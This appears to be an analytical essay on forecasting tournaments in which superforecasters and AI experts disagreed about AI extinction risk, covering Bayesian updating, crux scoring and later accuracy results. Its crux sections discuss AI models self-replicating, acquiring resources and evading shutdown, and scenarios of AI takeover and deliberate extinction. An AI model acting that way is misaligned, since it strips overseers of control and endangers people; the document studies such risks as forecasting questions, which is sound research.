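Full anonymity would have had drawbacks too. The organizers brought in experts partly so that superforecasters could learn from them, but a superforecaster reading an unsigned comment about neural networks can't tell whether a specialist or another amateur wrote it. Delphi panels can also reach agreement without anyone learning anything. A member who sees that the group's median is 3% may drift towards it simply because it is the median. Such drift would have narrowed the gap, but the organizers still wouldn't have known whether anyone found the other side's arguments convincing.

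### Different starting views and trusted evidence

Karger's main lesson, that people rarely give up strongly held beliefs, nearly restates the result. It explains the result only if we can say why arguments that convinced one group failed to convince the other.

Bayes' rule partly explains why the gap between the groups persisted. Suppose everyone in the tournament sees new evidence and agrees that it is three times as likely to appear in a world where AI causes extinction by 2100 as in one where it doesn't. A superforecaster at 0.38% should move to 1.1%, and an AI expert at 3% should move to 8.5%. Both have updated correctly and to the same degree, but the gap between them is still 2.1 in log-odds and has grown from 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

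Evidence that both sides interpret in the same way therefore can't bring them closer together on the log-odds scale. They converge only if one side knows something the other doesn't, if they come to weigh the evidence more similarly, or if each treats the other's opinion as evidence. A standoff between rational forecasters looks strange partly because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same starting beliefs can't go on disagreeing if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The experts and superforecasters almost certainly had different starting beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

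The forecasters also disagreed about what counts as evidence, as in the stalled exchange over Toby Ord's book. More time would not have settled that. They would have had to set AI aside and discuss when it makes sense to trust a philosopher's judgment about an event that has never happened.

The best evidence for a deeper difference in outlook is the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger thought this might reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. One of Karger's examples was the Cold War. Some people think the world came close to nuclear catastrophe and was lucky, while others think it was never that close. An opinion like that could affect someone's estimate of AI risk, and a summer of arguments about scaling and alignment would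 mostly not address it.

The correlation could also have other causes. Karger noted that someone who expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build, or nuclear war more likely, would raise all three estimates because of a single belief about AI. People may also differ in how they turn a vague feeling into a small number. According to Karger's paraphrase of a podcast interview, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of human extinction at about 15%. Many people who call themselves worried would give a lower number.

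FRI's survey of the public shows how much this can matter. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, which is between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten rare events with their actual probabilities and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million, although FRI had given them no arguments about AI. When FRI removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

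If the tournament's participants had similar habits, one person might express "very unlikely" as 3% and another as 0.3%. They could argue throughout the tournament without either finding a mistake in the other's reasoning. Morris also mentions that people often treat a tiny probability as zero in ordinary life, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Experts who had thought about extinction for years might be especially prone to giving the risk too much weight, and newcomers to treating it as zero.

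Differences in how the groups used numbers can't be the whole explanation, though. Karger reported that experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same median, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. So both groups could handle very small probabilities, and the experts didn't inflate every danger. The groups disagreed about risks that lack the long record geology and astronomy provide for natural extinction, where forecasters had to decide for themselves which past events were relevant.

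Self-selection probably added to the initial gap. A reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that spending months on a forecasting contest is fairly normal for a superforecaster but strange for a busy scientist. The scientists who joined might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could wipe out humanity. The reader suggested giving participants personality tests and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison. Self-selection plausibly explains why the experts started with higher estimates, but it is a poor explanation for why they kept them, since unusually open people should be easier to persuade.

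Team loyalty could explain the lack of movement more directly. One participant first blamed fading effort but later wrote that other reasons were stronger. This participant mentioned biases on both sides and wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Such identities had time to form during the second stage, when the groups worked apart.

The prizes may have reinforced this. Karger said teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and that winners received cash. If people voted while the groups were still separate, they were rewarding arguments that appealed to their own side. Even in mixed teams, superforecasters would usually have had the most votes.

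However, people need some feeling of belonging to be loyal, and the participant among the anonymous usernames had none. Both accounts could be accurate, since they come from different people who may have been on different teams. Superforecasters are the group more likely to have felt loyal, because they already shared an identity before the tournament.

### Looking for confirmation when nobody will check

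In the 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues write that the standoff would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians methodically weighing clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants had limited reasoning ability and searched for evidence for their own views "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded".

Experts who badly misjudge AI progress by 2024 will find out, and so will the organizers, who kept grant money in escrow to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. This gives experts a reason to look for evidence against their own views. They have no such reason when forecasting for 2100, and can keep reading writers who share their views. Karger and colleagues had already named slow feedback as an obstacle in the abstract of their 2022 plan.

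An experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris supports the idea that incentives matter. The organizers divided members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them all to forecast questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the third no incentive. Both paid groups were more accurate than the third. Like the third group, tournament participants had no such incentive for their own forecasts for 2100. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the people without incentives were searching for confirmation. They may have put in less effort.

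The journal article supports its account with two findings. People who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and they overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Karger gave a simpler possible explanation in the interview for the difference between long-run and short-run forecasts. At the start of an exponential curve, it's hard to tell whether the curve will keep rising. For example, imagine that some measure of AI ability stands at 1 in 2022. One forecast might have it doubling every five years indefinitely, while another has it growing at almost the same rate at first but leveling off at 100.

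| Year | Keeps doubling | Levels off at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 2100 | about 50,000 | just under 100 |

Two people with these forecasts would agree almost perfectly about 2030 and differ by a factor of 500 about 2100, even if neither was protecting a favourite belief. The tournament's milestone forecasts are compatible with a gap that opens gradually. For instance, the AI experts expected AI to have written at least three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the gap would also widen gradually if forecasters searched harder for confirmation of their beliefs as feedback became more distant.

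Morris concludes from the same short-run agreement that some of the questions were bad indicators. If worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show which group is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. That fits the idea that feedback that comes soon keeps people careful, but also the idea that both groups were reasonably careful throughout.

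The finding about extreme forecasts may also be partly circular. Karger said the organizers had sorted participants by their estimates of AI risk and compared the most and least worried thirds. If the organizers identified the strong proponents in the article in a similar way, those people were bound to give high estimates of long-run AI risk. The finding would then be informative only in showing that their short-run forecasts weren't unusual.

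The three deadlines for AI extinction allow another check, because only the date changes. If opinions drift apart because feedback is distant, the groups should disagree least about 2030 and most about 2100. Whether they do depends on the scale. The gap is larger for 2100 in percentage points, but in log-odds it shrinks from 5.3 for 2030 to 2.1 for 2100. The test isn't clean, because human survival to 2030 would barely distinguish a forecast of one in ten thousand from one of one in a million.

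People can also overestimate how many others agree with them even when they don't look for confirmation. Your own opinion is some evidence of what other people think. If you know only your own answer to a yes-or-no question, and at first considered every possible split between yes and no equally likely, you should expect two-thirds of other people to share your answer. An AI researcher whose colleagues all worry about extinction has a larger but biased sample, and could overestimate the superforecasters' concern by generalizing from the people they know.

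### Who predicted other people's forecasts best

Hadshar reports the median AI estimates of the top 20% of each group at predicting other participants' answers. The table compares them with each full group's medians.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Best-predicting superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe | All superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
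| AI catastrophe | Best-predicting AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | All AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Best-predicting superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI extinction | All superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Best-predicting AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| AI extinction | All AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

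The best predictors in each group were less worried than the group as a whole, except that the best-predicting superforecasters gave the same estimate for extinction by 2030 as superforecasters overall. The best predictors in the two groups also mostly disagreed less than the full groups did. For extinction by 2100, the best-predicting experts' median was 2.7 times that of the best-predicting superforecasters, compared with 7.9 times for the full groups. But for extinction by 2050, the ratio was 40, slightly higher than for the full groups.

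People who understand both sides may end up less worried, but a tendency to assume that others think like you would give less worried people an advantage in this contest even if they understood neither side better. Suppose that everyone's prediction of a group's median falls halfway, in log-odds, between the true median and their own forecast. Someone who puts the risk of AI extinction at 10% would predict 2% for the superforecasters and 5.5% for the experts. Someone who puts it at 0.5% would predict 0.44% and 1.2%. The true figures were 0.38% and 3%, so the second person's total error is less than half the first person's.

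This also means the table and the finding about overestimation may be partly the same evidence. Anyone who overestimated other people's forecasts lost points, so the strong believers in AI risk had less chance of reaching the top fifth.

Assuming that others agree with you can't explain everything in the table. On the AI question alone, it would favour people whose own forecasts fell between the two groups' medians, but both sets of best predictors had medians below that range. The organizers also scored predictions on other questions, which may account for some of the difference. The top fifth of experts was only five people, so its median is one person's forecast.

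Another objection, from Hadshar, is that superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known their friends' habits without having any special insight into the future. The experts came from several fields and many had probably never met, so they had less inside knowledge of one another.

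### Whether this accounts for the sceptics

Both findings in the journal article's abstract are about people who strongly believed in AI risk. An explanation of why the two groups didn't converge also has to cover the superforecasters, who didn't move towards the experts either and whose median fell slightly.

In principle, the sceptics had even less to fear from feedback on extinction, because nobody would survive to see that they were wrong, whereas survivors of a catastrophe could check who had dismissed the danger. The two groups' forecasts for 2100 did differ somewhat more on extinction than on catastrophe, by a factor of 7.9 compared with 5.6. The difference in feedback could explain this, but so could an ordinary disagreement about whether AI could reach people in remote places.

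Participants on each side thought the other side wasn't looking at the evidence. One superforecaster never found a way to get sceptical colleagues to look closely enough at recent AI progress to see why they disagreed. A sceptical participant similarly complained that worried people didn't look closely enough at criticism of their views. We would expect these complaints if everyone was searching for confirmation of their own views, but also if people had explained themselves badly.

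The group medians fit the account less well. The AI experts, who were much closer to the position the journal article criticizes, halved their median, while the superforecasters moved slightly further away from the experts. Even allowing for the experts who dropped out, the experts appear to have moved more toward the other side, so their stubbornness would be an odd main explanation for the continued disagreement.

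The sceptics' low estimates may instead come from feedback they had already received. Superforecasters built their records on questions with short deadlines, where assuming that things will go on much as before often works well. Someone who has learned this over hundreds of questions may apply it to the year 2100 without searching for anything to confirm it. The superforecasters and the experts disagreed about whether the assumption still holds over 78 years.

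All participants predicted both groups' forecasts, so the organizers could check whether the sceptics, like the strong believers, misjudged the other side. If the most sceptical superforecasters underestimated the experts' median by as much as the most worried experts overestimated the superforecasters', the explanation would apply to both sides. If the sceptics knew quite accurately what the experts believed and still didn't change their forecasts, they probably thought the experts were wrong.

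## The 2023 follow-up with 22 participants

In April and May 2023, the organizers ran a smaller, more closely supervised debate to find out why the tournament had produced so little agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups mostly did not move closer together, even though participants spent two months on AI alone, with moderators and regular calls. This format should have helped if slow replies, too many questions or misunderstandings had kept the groups apart in the tournament. The researchers tested four possible reasons for the disagreement: too little engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the long run, and differences in outlook that go beyond AI.

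### Who took part and what they did

Eleven "sceptics" came from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for reasoning well in writing and being cooperative. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for the study.

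Each participant forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the tournament, participants had to divide their time among many questions and several kinds of risk.

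Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also started forum threads on the main disputes and stepped in when the discussion turned combative. In the tournament, by contrast, participants had mostly argued in unmoderated comment threads about questions that FRI had written.

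The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, on how AI might transform this century. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned group had less assigned reading, so the sceptics had more opportunity to be persuaded.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
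|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Concerned figure as a multiple | 250 | 167 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The gap shrank by 20% measured in percentage points but by only 8% measured in log-odds. The log-odds reduction was 0.47, almost the same as in the tournament (0.45). The comparison is rough because the people and the question were different, but it gives no sign that the extra supervision brought people much closer together.

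It's doubtful that the sceptics moved towards the other side at all. Five raised their forecasts, not counting one who did so only to correct a typo, and four lowered them. The group's mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while its median rose.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, which had become much more visible after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's mean. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason.

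At most a few of these changes came from the debate. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who followed the same news without taking part, so nobody can say how many of the six would have lowered their forecasts anyway.

### Whether the groups had engaged and understood each other

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found "moderate evidence" against this. In a survey at the end of the project, they asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For example, both groups wrote that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the concern is based more on theory than on observed cases. One sceptic, called Blake in the report, wrote the other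 side's argument in character, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

This shows that the participants could recite the opposing arguments, which is fairly easy. The researchers compared the lists themselves, whereas a stricter test would have asked concerned participants to pick out which summaries of their position a sceptic had written. The lists also differed in at least one way. Sceptics often named caution about an unlikely but terrible outcome as one of the best arguments for concern. The concerned participants mentioned it much less, and people who put the risk at 25% don't need an argument about unlikely outcomes.

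Some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked whether people might converge if they worked together for longer or met in person. That is possible, but participants had already spent a median of 80 hours on the project, so unfamiliarity with the arguments is unlikely to explain the sceptics' low forecasts.

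### How they found and scored cruxes

If the groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030, the answer to some question about the next few years should reduce their disagreement. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for such questions. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk from AI if it happened.

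A good crux has a fair chance of going either way, and the answer would change the forecaster's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these two properties in a score called the value of information. Their worked examples match the standard formula for how much uncertainty an answer removes on average. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. If *c* is the chance that the crux event happens, and the forecast would become *p*₁ if it did and *p*₀ if it didn't, the score is

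H(*p*) − *c* H(*p*₁) − (1 − *c*) H(*p*₀)

In the follow-up's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, Alice's forecast would rise to 28%, and if it didn't, it would fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of Alice's uncertainty, which is about as much as the concerned group's leading cruxes would remove.

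Each participant's own most useful question was somewhat more informative. It would remove about 5% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and nearly 10% for the median sceptic.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and the sceptics gave 10%. But the median participant in each group wouldn't have changed their forecast of catastrophe whatever the answer. The same was true of whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

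### The best crux, worked through

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, counting both its quick and longer versions. The runner-up was best for seven.

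To show how much it would help, Rosenberg and colleagues used as an example the pair with the median result, Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 5.00 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 5.29 |
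| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 4.81 |

A positive finding would move the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer together only if the testers found nothing, because Yael would then worry less.

To get an expected gap, the researchers needed one probability for the pair. They took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

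0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points

or about one point less than now. In log-odds, the expected gap falls from 5.00 to 4.92, less than 2%.

Rosenberg and colleagues report slightly different figures, an expected gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. The 5.35% is correct on the scale they used to score cruxes, which in effect multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log-odds. But they appear to have applied it to the gap in percentage points. The reduction in that gap, calculated from the pair's forecasts, is 4.6%. The error is small and doesn't affect their conclusion.

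Even this modest convergence depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about what the testers will find. By Yael's odds, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to become less worried on average. The gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the outcome that would reassure Yael is more likely than Yael does.

Blake was also unusually hard to persuade. If the testers found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. That would close about 40% of the gap in log-odds. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected change.

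One sceptic, called James, saw no reason for alarm even then. James argued that the models might have the abilities "only barely" and that the discovery would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards. A positive finding would reassure some concerned participants, because it would mean that testing worked well enough to catch the danger early.

### Whether expectations for 2030 explain the gap

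Individually, the cruxes explain little of the gap. Ten unrelated cruxes that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would still leave about 60% of it, and the real ones overlap, because if AI evades shutdown, it probably also writes its own software. FRI didn't ask how people would update if several of these events happened together, and a combination might change more minds than the single questions suggest.

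The low scores are partly due to the sceptics' low starting point, which limited how well any crux could score. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A better question might still exist, but neither the 22 participants nor the staff thought of one in two months.

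### Where the groups agreed over the longer run

The groups' answers were much closer when the organizers asked about a wider range of harms and a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked everyone about a set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average self-rated wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The table compares the answers with those on narrower outcomes. A negative gap means the sceptics gave the higher figure.

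| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% | 5.3 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 3.8 |
| Any of the bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 1.9 |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% | −1.5 |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% | −3.2 |
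| Any of them in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.4 |

Widening the definition of harm closes most of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, even without extending the time period. Extending the period to 1,000 years closes most of the rest, because the sceptics expected the risk to be spread over the whole millennium, while the concerned group expected nearly all of it this century. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

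Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Three sceptics said this would never happen.

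In follow-up calls and written comments, sceptics explained the long delay by saying that a "long tail" of important jobs would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without widely deploying it, five times the concerned group's figure.

This is good evidence that the groups expected very different things after 2030, but they may have agreed less about the next 1,000 years than their totals suggest, because they may have had different disasters in mind. For the period to 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would deliberately cause extinction, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%, while the sceptics gave the higher estimate for people misusing AI in ways that make life miserable (4% against 2%). Two people who both say 35% agree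 on little if one is thinking of extinction and the other of widespread unhappiness. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also hard to interpret.

Members of the same group disagreed about whether some long-run developments would make catastrophe more or less likely. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave a 2% chance. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely because people might have learned to control an AI that makes everyone rich.

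### Whether they disagreed about more than AI

Rosenberg and colleagues also came to think the groups disagreed about how the world works and what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that large changes usually take a long time, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

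Teshi, a concerned participant, said the two groups start from different defaults. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a low chance of extinction, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, which gives a low chance of survival. Both calculations can be valid, but you can't use either to decide which list to start with.

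The crux scores give this idea some support. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from finding that the median superforecaster now put AI extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers wouldn't have changed their own forecasts at all. That question was also the most likely to widen the gap between the groups, because if the researchers didn't change their minds, the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics' forecasts would stay the same.

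Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that people would simply follow their peers. They think participants saw a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Even so, the two groups would look to different people for that sign.

Most of the other evidence is based on impressions. FRI didn't measure anyone's outlook separately from their opinions on AI, so it can't show that the outlook came first. Someone who already finds AI extinction implausible has reason to distrust a long theoretical argument for it. The sceptics also tended to meet deadlines and spend longer on each question, and the institute wondered whether they were more conscientious. But nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and those habits may just be what makes people good at forecasting tournaments.

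### Objections to the study

With eleven people in a group, the median is one person's forecast. Many of the cruxes were also too close in score to rank with confidence. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes of thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast of catastrophe to 37% if this happened, but after an hour they would have lowered it to 17%.

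The organizers kept the study small on purpose so that they could supervise everyone closely. That is reasonable for exploring why people disagree, but the small sample makes the crux scores less reliable.

Selection is a more serious problem for learning about the tournament. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, and the two groups started a factor of 250 apart, compared with 12 in the tournament. The sceptics' starting median was about a quarter of the superforecasters' final median in the tournament, and the concerned group's was eight times the AI experts'. People nearer the middle might have been easier to persuade. But the sources of a disagreement are easier to see in groups that disagree sharply, and the sceptics, at least, had all taken part in the tournament.

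The 2023 follow-up also defined the outcome differently, which makes its forecasts even harder to compare directly with the tournament's. Its definition is broader, so the same people should have given higher forecasts under it. The new definition can't explain why the two groups in 2023 disagreed, because both answered the same question, and they were still far apart on the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity.

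One reader of FRI's summary thought the definition was still too narrow. They broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but considered extinction about five times less likely, so they found the focus on extinction misleading. They also asked whether AI would count as the main force shaping the future if people freely took advice from AI systems that served their interests. FRI had acknowledged in the summary that its definition of an AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

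Participants in this kind of exercise also fairly often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated. Scholars in such projects can often test their views by running a study together, but the 2023 participants could not test their forecasts for 2100 that way.

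### Better questions from interviews

FRI also tried a different way of finding cruxes, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, then further events that would matter if those happened, forming a tree of possible futures. The researchers turned the results into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters scored how informative each question was.

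The follow-up compared some of its interview questions with the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

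The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because people write questions for forecasting sites about events that interest them rather than to find signs of extinction risk. The eight scorers were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, so the ninefold advantage may not hold for people who are more worried.

The interviews showed the same difference in interests as the 2023 debate. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also cared about whether researchers had managed to align AI with human goals. The two projects aren't fully independent, since the organizers of the debate had considered cruxes from these interviews. McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much a question would teach one person, rather than how much it would reduce disagreement between two people, and a question can teach an expert a lot without changing a superforecaster's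 mind.

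## What resolved questions and later surveys show about the two groups

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The extinction questions weren't among them, because their first deadline is the end of 2030. But the outcomes show which group more accurately predicted the next two or three years, including how fast AI would improve.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

Overall, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate. Raw scores depend on how hard the questions are, so the Forecasting Research Institute expressed differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. The most accurate group of participants and the least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size is the distance from the 50th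 percentile to the 57th.

A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant for accuracy, about the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

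The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A good score on such questions shows that a forecaster doesn't overreact to news. It is little evidence of whether the same person would recognize a real break with the past, since someone who always assumes that humanity will survive another year will be wrong only in the year it goes extinct.

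The two groups tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and there the superforecasters were further off. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so adjusting for the experts' optimism would have improved a forecast about hydrogen but worsened one about language models.

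### The AI results

Four of the resolved AI questions were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY has reading questions about long texts. The fourth question was about when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

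| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they were surprised too, and gave none of the outcomes as much as an even chance.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much these results should sway someone who, in 2022, trusted the two groups' views of AI progress equally. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the results were independent, this person should now favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because better language models raise scores on many tests at once. If the four together count as only one typical result,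 the odds are about 2.8 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, and in either case the superforecasters had more reason than the experts to revise their views of AI progress.

The superforecasters had already revised their forecasts for one test, MATH, during the tournament. In June and July 2022, as the first stage was ending, news spread of Minerva, a Google language model that raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023) compared the tournament's first and last forecasts for the test in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. At first the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%, but their later forecasts were much higher. The AI experts had started higher, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva before making their first forecasts. One participant wrote in a rationale that earlier forecasters had badly underestimated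 progress on MATH, and took this as a warning.

A single published result changed the superforecasters' minds about the MATH benchmark within months. Over the same period, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell slightly. They evidently didn't think an AI's skill at contest mathematics was much evidence of that risk.

Some relevant information was never shared in the debate. One participant learned GPT-4's MMLU results many months before the public did, and did not answer the question about that benchmark. Any expert who was confident because of private information like this would have had trouble explaining why to a superforecaster.

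### Whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy has therefore not yet shown whom to trust about 2100, though the organizers had hoped it would.

This result rules out a confident claim that the better forecasters are on one side, but it doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. Even if the calculation included all 169 participants, a correlation would have had to be larger than about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a weak link. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and many of those questions had nothing to do with AI. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

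### What faster progress implies about extinction

The superforecasters' mistake weakens their case on timelines. They gave a low estimate of the risk partly because they thought advanced AI might not arrive for a long time, and they underestimated progress on all four of these tests. But most of the gap between the groups came from how dangerous they thought advanced AI would be once it existed. If the superforecasters raised their probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070 from 13% to 100%, but kept their 1% probability of extinction in that case, their estimate of the risk would still be only 1%, a third of the AI experts' final median.

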